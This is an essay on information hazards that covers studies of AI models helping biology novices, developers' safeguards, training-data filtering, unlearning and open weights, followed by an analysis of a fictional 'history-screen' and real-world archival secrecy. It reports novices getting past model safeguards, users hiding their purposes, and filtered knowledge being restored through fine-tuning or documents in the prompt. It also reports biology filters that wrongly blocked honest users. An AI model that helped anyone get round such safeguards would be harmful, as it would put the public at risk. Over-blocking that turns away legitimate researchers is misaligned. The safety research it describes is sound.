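In 2005 Bruce Alberts defended publishing a bioterrorism paper on the ground that a Google search would turn up the same facts. But a searcher still had to think of the right words, open the right results and understand them. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of that for the searcher. Developers train the model on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet, by having it repeatedly predict the next word. The model retains much of the information in the text and can later answer questions without looking anything up.

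### From searching to asking

The first people to doubt that AI models would help terrorists repeated Alberts's argument. They said that models don't run experiments, so they could offer nothing that an ordinary search engine wouldn't also find. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* recounts this view and quotes a reply from Jasper Götting of the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, who sees "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting one combined answer and searching for the pieces, probably without success.

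AI models make the largest difference when a method is scattered across several publications. Suppose someone needs one fact from each of five papers and has a 50 percent chance of finding each paper and recognising what matters in it. They will get all five facts about 3 percent of the time. If a model raises their chance to 90 percent for each paper, they will get all five about 59 percent of the time, nearly 19 times as often, although nobody has published anything new.

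Quist accepted that a collection of public facts could itself be secret if assembling it took expertise. A model can do a rough version of that work for anyone who asks. It can also put a paper written for virologists into plain language and answer follow-up questions. So the fact that information is already public is a weaker reason to call it harmless than it was in 2005.

Models also reduce the effort of using the published record. Someone who only briefly wants to do harm may get much further with a chatbot before losing interest. The students in Beijing needed someone to tell them where to look, and a model can do that in reply to a vague question.

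However, the five-paper example assumes the model's answers are right, and it ends once the reader has the facts. Two experiments published in February 2026 tested how much models help people with little or no laboratory biology experience. In one, participants answered questions on a computer, and in the other they did laboratory work.

### Novices at a keyboard

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of hard biology problems to solve on a computer. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English or philosophy alternated between using AI models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, mostly did one long task each, either with or without models. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

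Novices who used AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices who didn't (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also done four of the problem sets without models, and the assisted novices outscored them on three. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so they might have done better with more time. Nearly 90 percent of the novices reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

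AI models often did better alone than when novices used them. On a test of practical virology, leading experts scored 22 percent on average, novices using models scored 28 percent, and recent models alone scored 55 to 61 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The novices evidently either didn't get the models' best answers or didn't recognise good ones.

### Novices in a laboratory

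In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of whether such help carries over to laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with minimal laboratory experience. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

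The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training but no instruction in laboratory methods, and worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks.

Few people succeeded. Four did with AI models (5.2 percent) and five without them (6.6 percent), a difference that chance easily explains (P = 0.759). In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 47 experts in biosecurity or virology and 30 superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. Hong's team reports that the predicted success rates were higher, at 27 percent with models and 12 percent without.

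The trial had only nine successes in total, which is too few to settle much. The result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The rest of the data suggests a modest benefit. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. On the task that involved keeping human cells alive, 68.8 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers also pooled all the tasks and estimated that access to models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it draws on far more than nine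 successes. If the estimate is right, these models gave novices some help but did not make them several times as likely to succeed.

Much the same models had quadrupled novices' accuracy in work at a keyboard, but some of that benefit did not carry over to the laboratory. This was presumably partly because laboratory work requires tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as more helpful than any single AI model. But tacit knowledge was less of an obstacle in some tasks than the researchers had expected. They had thought the cell task would be hard to learn without a teacher, but more than half of the people with only the internet managed it.

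The models' mistakes also contributed to the loss. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The participants seem to have noticed. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with models came to think them less useful, while those without became more confident that models would have helped.

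Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to see how much the wrong answers mattered. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials on paper before doing any manual work. According to the original records, 56 people with models chose correctly, and 12 of them went on to succeed. But many of the 56 had asked for a wide selection that happened to include the right items, and only 29 used a combination and a method that could have worked. The success rate at the manual step was therefore perhaps 41 percent (12 of 29), not the 21 percent (12 of 56) that had made poor manual skill look like the main problem.

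Nobody can tell whether the people who chose wrongly would have failed at the laboratory work anyway. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and they expect a new trial to show a larger benefit. That is plausible, but forecasters overestimated the benefit last time. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models.

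Even a larger benefit in the trial would have left participants far from completing a whole project on their own. The trial supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and didn't require anyone to combine the tasks. Ouagrham-Gormley found that state weapons programmes struggled with this kind of integration. However, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard.

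### Anthropic's judgement of its own models

AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all added precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training make biological weapons. Anthropic judges its models against two thresholds and reports its conclusions in documents called system cards. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's policy, describes the first threshold, CB-1, as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training produce and use known chemical or biological weapons. The second, CB-2, concerns new weapons, and whether a model could replace the very specialised experts a well-funded team would otherwise need.

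Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, because it still has weaknesses that limit its ability to substitute for scarce experts. Anthropic had reached the same judgement about Claude Opus 5 in July. It judged that a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, offered limited help to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons, though it was unsure how much.

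These are a company's opinions of its own products, and outsiders can check only some of the evidence. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for one of the CB-2 judgements, noted how much the company depends on labour-intensive tests. Treating a model as CB-1 is also partly a precaution and doesn't imply that anyone has seen a novice make a weapon with the model's help. The one large trial of novices used models from the year before.

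Anthropic has responded by restricting what its models will answer. In September, it released its flagship model in two forms, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards against some work in biology and cybersecurity.

Like supervised rooms, these safeguards turn away honest readers. In August 2026 Anthropic cut biology blocks on an earlier version of Fable by about 85 percent because too many had been false alarms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The company continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where useful and dangerous research overlap. False alarms are hard to avoid when dangerous users are rare. If one biology question in 100,000 came from someone dangerous, a filter that wrongly blocked 1 percent of honest questions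 would stop about 1,000 of them for every dangerous one.

Unlike the publisher of a book, however, a company that runs a model on its own computers can see what people ask it. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which working scientists had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. It banned the accounts, but CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* quotes the company as saying it could not "assert that they intended harm". Some of the users had hidden the purpose of their work, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. All of them were already trained, so they were better able than novices to spot errors in the models' answers and use the correct information.

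### Leaving hazardous text out of the training data

Blocking a hazardous question leaves the knowledge in the model. A developer can instead remove hazardous documents from the training text so that the model never learns their contents, though people can still read the published documents.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this and published their procedure. They first had an AI model draw up a list of terms from about 24,000 documents on sensitive areas of biology. The list had roughly 6,000 terms, according to a shorter account, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, by EleutherAI, the research group that led the work. A simple program then searched more than 400 million training documents for those terms, and about 92 percent of the documents passed this check.

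The rest went to a classifier, a small AI model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples to tell sensitive biology from ordinary text. It scored each document, and the researchers discarded those above a set threshold. They then trained new models from scratch on what was left. The classifier added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

They also tested a cruder filter that skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had flagged. It removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 percent in a shorter final phase. A milder version used the crude filter in the main phase and the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96 percent.

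Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, which is small by current standards. The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with questions about related but harmless biology so that they could publish the results. Someone who always picked the longest of the four answers would score 46 percent on the public version of the test, so the researchers made two harder versions. The filtered models did no better than chance on the version that hid the alternative answers from them. They showed no loss in common sense, reading comprehension or subjects outside biology, although O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

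Anthropic reported a similar experiment in the same month, with a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of identifying text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The most accurate used a large model that was too expensive to run on all the training data, so they chose a much smaller model trained for the task. They then trained pairs of models, one with the flagged text and one without. They describe the scale of these models only as "medium".

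Filtering the training data lowered accuracy on questions about weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points better than guessing, and filtering removed a third of that margin. Scores for prose, code, general knowledge and natural science did not fall significantly. These results are encouraging about side effects, but the unfiltered model knew so little about weapons that they are weak evidence of whether filtering would make a capable model safe.

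Chen and colleagues also tried using the large model to recheck whatever the small one had flagged. This slightly increased the trained model's knowledge of weapons. They suspect the large model had done well in testing because the test documents were artificial, which made them easier to sort than real ones. Officials who classify paper records also have trouble sorting them, because it is hard to write down in advance what makes a document dangerous.

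### Does the knowledge stay out?

Anyone who has a copy of a model can keep training it, so a developer planning to release one needs to know whether further training will restore the missing knowledge. Anthropic left that question for later work. O'Brien and colleagues tested it by training their filtered models on sensitive biology text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards that developers add after training.

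The researchers don't think that is much in absolute terms, because someone able to run a hundred steps could usually run thousands. They think good text would be harder to get. The harmless stand-in they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a truly hazardous collection might need rarer expertise. The filter would then delay people without money or expert help much longer than people with both.

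The researchers also withheld the text they had filtered out, as a precaution. Any filter produces such a collection, and the more precise the filter, the more useful the collection would be to an attacker. A developer can at least keep it inside one company, whereas a government that recalls a report has to tell every library the report's title.

Other researchers had found that filtering does not reliably stop models from using toxic language or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien's team suspects that filtering works on precise facts because only a small share of the documents contain them. If so, it should work better on data hazards than on idea hazards, since general ideas appear in news stories, novels and history books. The team also trained the model on false biology, hoping to make it even less useful to an attacker, but this worked no better than filtering and often raised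 the model's score.

Nobody knows how well any of this holds for the largest models. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data, as the Livermore physicists did with bomb design.

### Handing the document back

A model trained on text from which hazardous documents were filtered out can still use those documents if they appear in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered about as well as unfiltered ones. Many chatbots can now search the web, so they may retrieve a document that a developer removed from the training text.

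The researchers suggest in a footnote that this matters less than it seems to, because a person who can use a search tool doesn't need the model. Alberts made the same argument, and it overlooks the help a model gives in choosing, combining and explaining what it finds. But the researchers' experiment doesn't show that a filtered model can give that help, because they wrote the questions to be trivial for a non-expert with the passage in hand. Reconciling twenty papers is much harder than looking up one answer, and a model that has not been trained on a subject may be bad at it, as a human reader new to the subject would be.

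A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's handling of hazardous topics after training, had some success. Models with this safeguard often failed to give the answer even when given the passage. But no combination of safeguards withstood everything the researchers tried.

The ability to use new documents may even be an advantage for a company that keeps control of its model. The company could train the model without the hazardous material and act as custodian of a separate database containing it, which the model would consult only for users the company trusts. The model would then give full answers to a vaccine researcher but not to a stranger.

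### Unlearning

Retraining a large model from scratch is very expensive, so many researchers have looked for ways to remove knowledge from a trained one. They call this unlearning, and it is the closest thing in AI to retroactive removal.

In their review of the field, O'Brien and colleagues conclude that existing methods for removing knowledge from a trained model are vulnerable to attack, prone to serious side effects and hard to evaluate. Knowledge that seems to have gone can often be recovered with little effort. The usual explanation is that these methods teach a model not to express the knowledge but leave most of it in place. They may also damage harmless knowledge, because the same parameters store that too. Chen and colleagues give these difficulties as their reason for filtering the text before training.

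Timing therefore matters as it did for the fission papers. Excluding hazardous information before training is feasible, at least for small models, but removing it afterwards mostly isn't. A developer who discovers a hazard after training may have to choose between blocking questions about it and training a new model.

### Models that nobody can recall

Blocks, account bans and replacement models all depend on the developer keeping the model on its own computers. Some developers instead publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. The advantages are that outside researchers can study the model and control of AI is less concentrated in a few companies. But the developer can no longer see what people ask the model or make them keep its safeguards.

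Once a model's weights are available, nobody can "implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies", according to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues. Recalling a model is harder than recalling a report held by 500 libraries, because nobody has a list of the people who downloaded it, every copy is complete, and each owner can make more. A surviving copy of the model may also contain traces of thousands of documents, rather than a single report, and be able to explain them.

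In 2025, O'Brien's team estimated that openly released models were about six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, restrictions on a closed model delay general access to similar abilities by about the same amount of time. Defenders could use the time, but even a year is short for developing a vaccine or changing how laboratories check their customers.

Filtering the training data is the only one of these measures that still partly works on a downloaded copy, since nobody can simply switch it off. A developer has to filter, and decide which knowledge is hazardous, before release, because it can't correct an omission in copies that other people already hold. Other developers would have to filter too, since a single capable model trained on unfiltered text would be enough to supply everyone with the hazardous information. Filtering the next model also doesn't affect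 the unfiltered ones that people have already downloaded.

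## What is a full history-screen, and why would it cover all of history?

A history-screen would keep the whole record of the past from later generations of people, much as filtering keeps hazardous text out of a model's training. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, invented the idea for his stories, and it is useful only as a thought experiment. The stories illustrate how the parts of such a policy might fit together, but they are not evidence that it would work.

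### The Great Screen

Dath ilan is a parallel Earth whose people are much better at cooperating. It has a billion inhabitants and a single world government, and its technology is no more advanced than ours. The essay *review planecrash* calls it "quasi-utopian". Yudkowsky and a co-author who uses the name Lintamande wrote *Planecrash*, a story more than a million words long. Its hero, Keltham, dies in a plane crash in dath ilan and ends up in a world with magic and gods.

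Keltham knows very little about his world's past. According to *dath ilan*, a wiki page on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, his civilization found it necessary to cut its entire history off from its present, so it hid all the old books and mothballed all the old cities. *Planecrash* calls this the Great Screen. The Glowfic Wiki, a fan guide to this kind of collaborative fiction, adds that the Screen came at great expense and that the reasons for it are secret.

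History can be hidden without being destroyed. Yudkowsky has written that very few people in dath ilan now know what its prescientific history was like, which implies that a few still do. The past may also survive in frozen people, because dath ilan freezes almost everyone who dies, hoping to revive them later. One reader pointed out that these people would make it nearly impossible to seal the past a second time.

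The Screen hides what people did but leaves most of what they found out about nature in the textbooks, so removing a dangerous fact of physics would take a separate effort. Keltham can explain atoms, the periodic table and the chemistry of fire to a roomful of students. He also knows that humanity's ancestors used fire before they looked fully human, because that is public knowledge in dath ilan. But when he asks what people did with the discovery and a student guesses that they blew up their enemies, he can only say that it's possible, since nobody knows any longer.

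### The Keepers and the closed meeting

Dath ilan leaves dangerous ideas to a group called the Keepers, who train in reasoning much more rigorously than other people and act as a counterweight to the government. In the LessWrong page's example, dath ilan's equivalent of Leo Szilard took her idea for nuclear weapons to the Keepers before she eventually told the government. The real Szilard had no such group and had to persuade his colleagues one laboratory at a time.

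The Keepers can steer society without giving their reasons. Dath ilan relies heavily on prediction markets, in which people bet on what will happen if the government adopts a policy, and the Keepers sometimes bet against a policy. They bet against a proposal to teach ordinary children more computer science, saying only that people would later vote that it had been a bad idea. A character who follows these markets has no idea what harm they feared. The same character admits that corrupt Keepers could steer the whole civilization this way.

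One story describes how dath ilan came to put survival ahead of prosperity. A few generations before the main events, the highest Keeper met secretly with the nine Legislators at the top of the government, then called an emergency closed assembly of the 324 Representatives. She told them that the universe was more dangerous than people had hoped. She wanted to slow or halt several major technologies, backed by far more electronic surveillance than anyone had considered allowing. About a fifth of the world's smart people would pretend to burn out or retire and then work on a secret project.

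The Keeper did not give the assembly her full reasons. Explaining them to 324 people would have added a noticeable risk, because dath ilan had not yet set up ways to stop the information from spreading. She then killed herself, which convinced the Representatives that the danger was serious, and they adopted the plan.

### Was the Screen about AI?

Many readers think the Keepers hid the prospect of advanced AI so that a secret laboratory could learn to make it safe before anyone else tried to build it. That would fit the closed meeting and the bet against computer science, but it is an inference.

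*Planecrash* hints at this answer and also offers another. After meeting real gods, Keltham wonders whether dath ilan once had gods too, and whether the Screen protects people who might pray to them if they knew how. He thinks that if that's wrong, he still can't explain why he never came across any standard speculation about "hypothetical superagents", which plenty of people could have thought of. The missing speculation is a hint that the reason is AI, but Keltham doesn't solve the puzzle.

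Yudkowsky's first account of dath ilan is more direct about AI and has no Screen. In an April Fools' Day post, he pretended to be an average person from dath ilan who had woken up in Yudkowsky's body and had no original ideas. The narrator recalls that nobody at home talked about nanotechnology, superviruses or advanced machine intelligence. He suspects the people in charge had decided public discussion would not help. He also recalls that computing stalled about ten years before he left, and he is fairly sure dath ilan could have built faster chips if the people in charge had thought it wise.

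The Screen does not appear in that post, according to the LessWrong page, or in the other accounts of dath ilan outside the collaborative stories, according to the Glowfic Wiki. So in the early version, dath ilan kept quiet about AI and slowed down computing without hiding its past. This makes it harder to argue that AI alone explains why the later version seals all of its history.

The Screen is also convenient for a storyteller. According to the LessWrong page, characters from dath ilan arrive in cruder societies with little idea of what poor coordination looks like, and they have to learn from experience. Sealing only the history of computers would not have had this effect, so Yudkowsky would have needed to seal all of history for his plots, whether or not he also had a careful argument for doing so.

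Yudkowsky does not appear to have said publicly whether Earth should seal its past. In online discussions of how dath ilan handles AI, readers argued about how confident its people could be of surviving, and about whether an invented world can teach anyone anything. One recalled his advice not to generalise from fictional evidence. Anyone arguing for a real history-screen has to assemble the case from hints in the stories and fill in the rest.

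### The case for sealing every subject

A gap in the record shows people where to look. If an archive omits only the history of computing, a curious reader knows which subject to investigate. Suppose 100 subjects might contain something dangerous. Sealing all of them, rather than just one, reveals that there is a danger somewhere but not which subject contains it.

Part of this argument is in Yudkowsky's own writing. Keltham and the April Fools' Day narrator both become suspicious because nobody at home discussed a subject that should have interested many people. Their suspicion is about missing speculation, so extending the argument to missing history is a reconstruction. The CIA did something similar to a full history-screen, on a small scale, when it withdrew unclassified records from the National Archives to disguise which ones were sensitive.

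Sealing all of history hides which subject is dangerous only if the custodians don't hint at it in other ways. The Keepers' bet against computer science lessons singles out a subject. Readers have noticed that anyone who bets on the basis of a secret reveals some of it. One reply was that the Keepers care more about stopping dangerous work than about keeping the secret perfectly. That priority is reasonable, but it gives up some of the protection that sealing harmless subjects was meant to provide.

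The speed of past progress is another clue. Someone who has seen only today's computers can't tell whether they took 40 years to develop or 400, but one old machine with a date on it is enough for anyone to work out a rate and project it forward. If the machine is 20 years old and about 1,000 times slower than a new one, computers have doubled in speed about ten times in 20 years, or once every two years.

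The clearest statement of this point is in Ozy Brennan's fan fiction *dark ilan*. A Keeper explains that the Keepers are more worried about people finding out how quickly computers are supposed to improve than about people knowing that a thinking machine is possible.

The rest of the case is a reconstruction. Even if custodians wanted to hide only the pace of progress, they could not list in advance every record that reveals it. Old price lists, job advertisements, photographs of offices and the plots of novels would all help a reader work out when computers arrived. This is the mosaic problem again, but here anything ever written could be one of the pieces.

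Sealing everything removes the need for such a list. It also lets people do the sealing without learning the secret, because a librarian told to lock up everything written before a certain year learns only the cutoff year.

These are fairly good reasons to seal every subject if a society is going to seal anything. They are much weaker reasons to seal every century, because custodians could seal all records from the past 200 years and leave older ones open.

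### Why not just the last two centuries?

Brennan's story is about this weakness. Its hero, Vellam, is a former cheese inspector of average intelligence. He worked out for himself that artificial general intelligence was possible, kept quiet for two years, then reported it and moved to the secret laboratory where dath ilan does its AI research. Now he tells a Keeper that "bubbling" history, as the story calls it, doesn't make sense.

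Everyone in dath ilan can see self-driving cars, computer vision and programs that trade in prediction markets. Vellam says all of these are much bigger hints that a general thinking machine is possible than knowing whether fire came before agriculture. People do take such hints, since one in ten of those at the laboratory had worked out the secret about AI on their own.

The Keeper answers with her point about speed, which is a good reply but a limited one. Ordinary people in her world believe that computers improve slowly or not at all, and a person who considers a thinking machine possible but centuries away has little reason to start building one.

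But sealing the past can protect that belief only if computers are improving slowly now. An engineer who has watched them double in speed every two years doesn't need an archive to know that they can improve quickly. Custodians would therefore have to slow computing first and then hide the earlier period of fast progress. Yudkowsky's world seems to have slowed computing, since participants in the closed meeting agreed to technology controls and the April Fools' Day narrator remembers computing coming to a stop.

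Vellam's next objection is stronger. He says that if computers developed quickly, hiding how quickly they developed requires screening less history, perhaps the century or two before their invention.

Some arithmetic supports his claim. Suppose computers became a million times faster in 40 years, which is about 20 doublings, or one every two years. If the open record stops 200 years ago, a reader knows only that the speedup happened sometime since then. Even if she guesses its total size correctly, if she spreads it evenly over the 200 years she will estimate one doubling every ten years, five times slower than the actual rate.

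The same arithmetic gives the custodians a reason to set the cutoff earlier than Vellam suggests. If the last open records describe candles and carts, everyone can see that all of modern technology appeared within 200 years, and may expect as much again in the next 200. A cutoff 2,000 years ago would make the average pace look ten times slower. Moving it back to 5,000 years ago, roughly when writing began, would make the pace look only another two and a half times slower, and would seal another 3,000 years of records.

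The cutoff date could also be a clue, because sealing history from just before the first computers would draw attention to computers. Custodians could avoid this by choosing a much earlier date at random. They might then have to seal the Renaissance, but they would not need to seal the history of the first cities.

Brennan's version of the Screen also hides more than Yudkowsky's. Vellam is grateful that he can finally read about human evolution, which the public in his world apparently can't. In *Planecrash*, Keltham knows about humanity's prehuman ancestors without any special access, so part of Vellam's complaint doesn't apply to the original. But hiding the thousands of years between the first farms and the first computers still needs explaining.

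### The Keeper's other answers

The Keeper tells Vellam that he is wrongly assuming AI is the only danger worth worrying about, and gives engineered pandemics and nanotechnology as other examples. Vellam asks whether engineered pandemics appeared at the same time as writing. He's right that neither technology is old enough to justify the Screen.

She could have made a better argument for sealing old records by citing hazards that really are ancient, though sealing the records would probably not remove much of the danger. Histories written long before modern science describe plagues that emptied cities, which could give a reader the general idea of using disease as a weapon. They are also full of template hazards, such as massacres and seizures of power that someone might imitate. But medical textbooks would still give readers the first idea, because doctors have to know how diseases spread,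 and people can think of seizing power without having read about anyone who did.

The Keeper also answers that Vellam hasn't specialised in the subject and naturally doesn't know some of it. This may be true, since outsiders can't evaluate evidence that they aren't allowed to see, but custodians could say the same about any policy. Vellam faces a similar difficulty when he complains that dath ilan trains everybody to avoid information hazards, yet he has never had proof of a dangerous one, and the Keeper asks whether he would expect to be told.

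Keepers in the story swear never to lie, although they may mislead people with technically accurate statements. Vellam notices that she has questioned his evidence and assumptions without ever saying he is wrong.

### What the supernatural ending adds

He turns out to be right. AI is the lesser secret, which the Keepers can safely let people discover and which they use as a test of character. The greater secret is that the universe is full of superintelligences that don't care about humans, and that certain rites attract their attention. People throughout history have used these rites to bargain with them. The Keepers sealed the past because they "could think of no other way to hide all the evidence".

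Brennan treats much of this as comedy, and cats turn out to have been intelligent all along. But the ending gives a reason to screen all of history, which the Keeper's earlier answers did not. The danger is as old as human history, and evidence of it could turn up in a chronicle from any century, so neither a list of forbidden subjects nor a cutoff date would be enough. A reader who found the evidence could also act on it alone, without a laboratory or plutonium. Keltham's guess about forgotten gods would justify the Great Screen in the same way.

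Without the magic, the Keeper has no convincing reason to seal thousands of years of history, because AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons are all recent. Her point about the speed of computing still holds, but it supports a much shorter seal, combined with controls that keep computing slow.

The story also shows a problem with sealing harmless material as a disguise. Vellam already knew the secret about AI when he noticed that the Screen covered far more than that secret could explain, so he looked for another.

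## Could a real society carry out a history-screen?

A real society would start with nearly 200 governments, billions of people who remember the past, and no complete list of its own records. It would not have dath ilan's world government or talent for cooperation.

Nearly all of those governments would have to agree, since one that refused could supply everyone else with the information. Officials would have to find the paper and digital copies, and persuade or force people to keep quiet. Somebody would have to rewrite the textbooks and deal with the old buildings, coins and machines. Custodians whom the public trusted would have to keep the sealed records and enforce the rules for as long as the danger lasted.

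### Witnesses and physical traces

An agreement between governments would be hard to reach and even harder to verify. Governments use old records to prove where their borders are and who owes them money. A government that secretly kept its archive would also know things its rivals had forgotten, so each would have a reason to cheat and to suspect the others.

Witnesses are a problem even for a state with a large police force. Graeme Smith, a researcher at the Australian National University, describes how three officers questioned Dayton Lekner, a doctoral student, for three hours in a Shanghai police station. Lekner had been talking to people in China about the Hundred Flowers Movement, a 1950s campaign in which Mao invited criticism of the Communist Party, and the party then persecuted more than half a million people. Six decades later, the authorities were still worried about what people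 in their seventies, eighties and nineties might say. A worldwide screen would have to silence everyone. If one person in a million wrote down what they remembered, a world of eight billion people would produce 8,000 accounts.

After about a century the witnesses would be dead, though many would have told their children. Physical traces last longer. Between 1945 and 1980, governments tested nuclear weapons in the open air, and the fallout left a layer of plutonium in lake beds and ice around the world. Nobody could remove all of it, and a geologist who found some could infer that somebody had once set off nuclear explosions.

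### How long would the reading take?

The best estimate of the labour comes from the opposite task, deciding which secrets to release. The National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) considered the department's 280 million classified pages. An experienced reviewer could read about 200 pages a day, and a second person checked the result at about twice that speed. At 240 working days a year, the job would take almost 9,000 person-years and cost $900 million. About 200 people had the authority to declassify documents, so they would have needed about 45 years working full-time. Galison misreads the estimate as 9,000 years of work for the department's existing reviewers.

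Galison estimates that the Library of Congress holds 7.5 billion pages, about 27 times as many. At the same pace, reading them would take about 240,000 person-years and cost about $24 billion. A staff of 10,000 could finish in 24 years. A rich society could afford this if it badly wanted to read its whole national library. The United States spent $5.5 billion in 2001 alone on keeping its classified documents secure, according to the official figure Galison cites.

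But the library is only a small part of the record. It leaves out most company files, private letters and foreign archives, and much of the internet. Officials can't tell when they have found every record if they don't know how many exist, and even the Energy Department didn't know how many it had. It had no master index of its historical documents, and its estimate of 280 million pages, which included duplicates, was ten times what it had announced in December 1993.

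Machines have made the reading much cheaper. The State Department has to review its classified diplomatic cables when they are 25 years old, and its *State AI Pilot Results June 24 2024* (2024) calls doing this by hand "unsustainable" as the number of cables grows. The department trained a model on human reviewers' earlier decisions and tried it on more than 78,000 cables from 1997. The model agreed with human reviewers 97 to 99 percent of the time and cut staff hours by at least 60 percent, according to FedScoop's *How the State Department used AI and machine learning to revolutionize records*. The model cost $400,000 to develop, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Leadership program inspires an AI revolution at the State Department*.

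These were good conditions for a machine, because cables have a uniform layout and people had already labelled thousands of them. The remaining 1 to 3 percent is still about 800 to 2,300 cables, and 1 percent of the Library of Congress would be 75 million pages. A model could also agree with reviewers and still be wrong. The National Research Council's committee had heard that officials applying the same guidance could reach "startlingly different conclusions" about a document, and a model trained on their decisions would learn their mistakes. The American Historical Association points out that the State Department's algorithm doesn't understand the information it sorts.

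Large language models can handle more varied text. If a page contains 500 tokens and a model can process a million tokens for a dollar, reading 7.5 billion pages would cost less than $4 million, excluding scanning. The US government is already planning to use AI to review documents. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that a Pentagon memo of 5 October 2026 orders a trial of AI tools for classifying and declassifying documents. The department has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Engadget's *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents* reports that American border officials planned to have AI recommend what to black out in public records requests, with employees checking the results. An expert quoted there warned that AI could become "a very powerful tool for secrecy".

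### Sealing by date

A full history-screen appears to make all this reading unnecessary, because a librarian needs only the date on the cover to decide whether to seal a document. The National Research Council's committee rejected declassifying old documents in bulk because some would still contain secrets. Sealing them in bulk has the opposite problem of locking up harmless documents, but a full screen accepts that in advance.

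But the librarian can seal only the copies in her own library. With hundreds of copies in separate hands, even a very thorough search will probably miss a few. She also can't use the date on the cover to find new books that describe the past.

A recent AI project shows how hard it is to separate documents by date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a language model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They wanted to exclude everything later, which is a history-screen in reverse. But some modern documents carried the wrong date, and some old books had newer introductions or footnotes, so they built a filter to detect words and phrases from after 1930. The finished model, talkie, could still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. An earlier, smaller version could name Franklin Roosevelt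 as president and list laws he had signed.

Custodians would also have to remove the past from documents that people still needed. Physics textbooks explain who discovered what and when, and court judgments cite earlier cases. A doctor may need the results of a trial from 50 years ago. To keep its science, law and medicine, a society would need people to read all of it and remove the history. A blanket seal on old documents would save the work of reviewing them, but newer documents would still need a great deal of work.

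### Burned books, closed stacks and missing articles

No government is known to have sealed its whole past to protect people from dangerous knowledge. The closest attempts were narrower, and rulers made them for political reasons.

In 213 BC the chancellor to China's first emperor proposed burning most histories and classical works in private hands, so that scholars could not use the past to criticise the present. The main account comes from Sima Qian, a historian who wrote about a century later, and modern historians doubt parts of it. The order spared books on medicine, divination and farming, and the court's own scholars could keep their copies. One scholar is said to have hidden the *Book of Documents* in a wall and recovered part of it after the Qin dynasty fell. Sima Qian wrote that the classics reappeared because many families had hidden them, whereas the chronicles of Qin's rival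 states were lost because they had been stored in one place.

The Soviet Union kept most of its banned books in closed library departments, each known as a spetskhran, which readers could enter only with special permission. Bolshakova (2025), in *Spetskhran as a Distinct Feature of the Soviet System*, traces these departments from the years just after the 1917 revolution to their final form at the end of the 1930s. By 1985 the one at the Lenin Library in Moscow held more than a million items.

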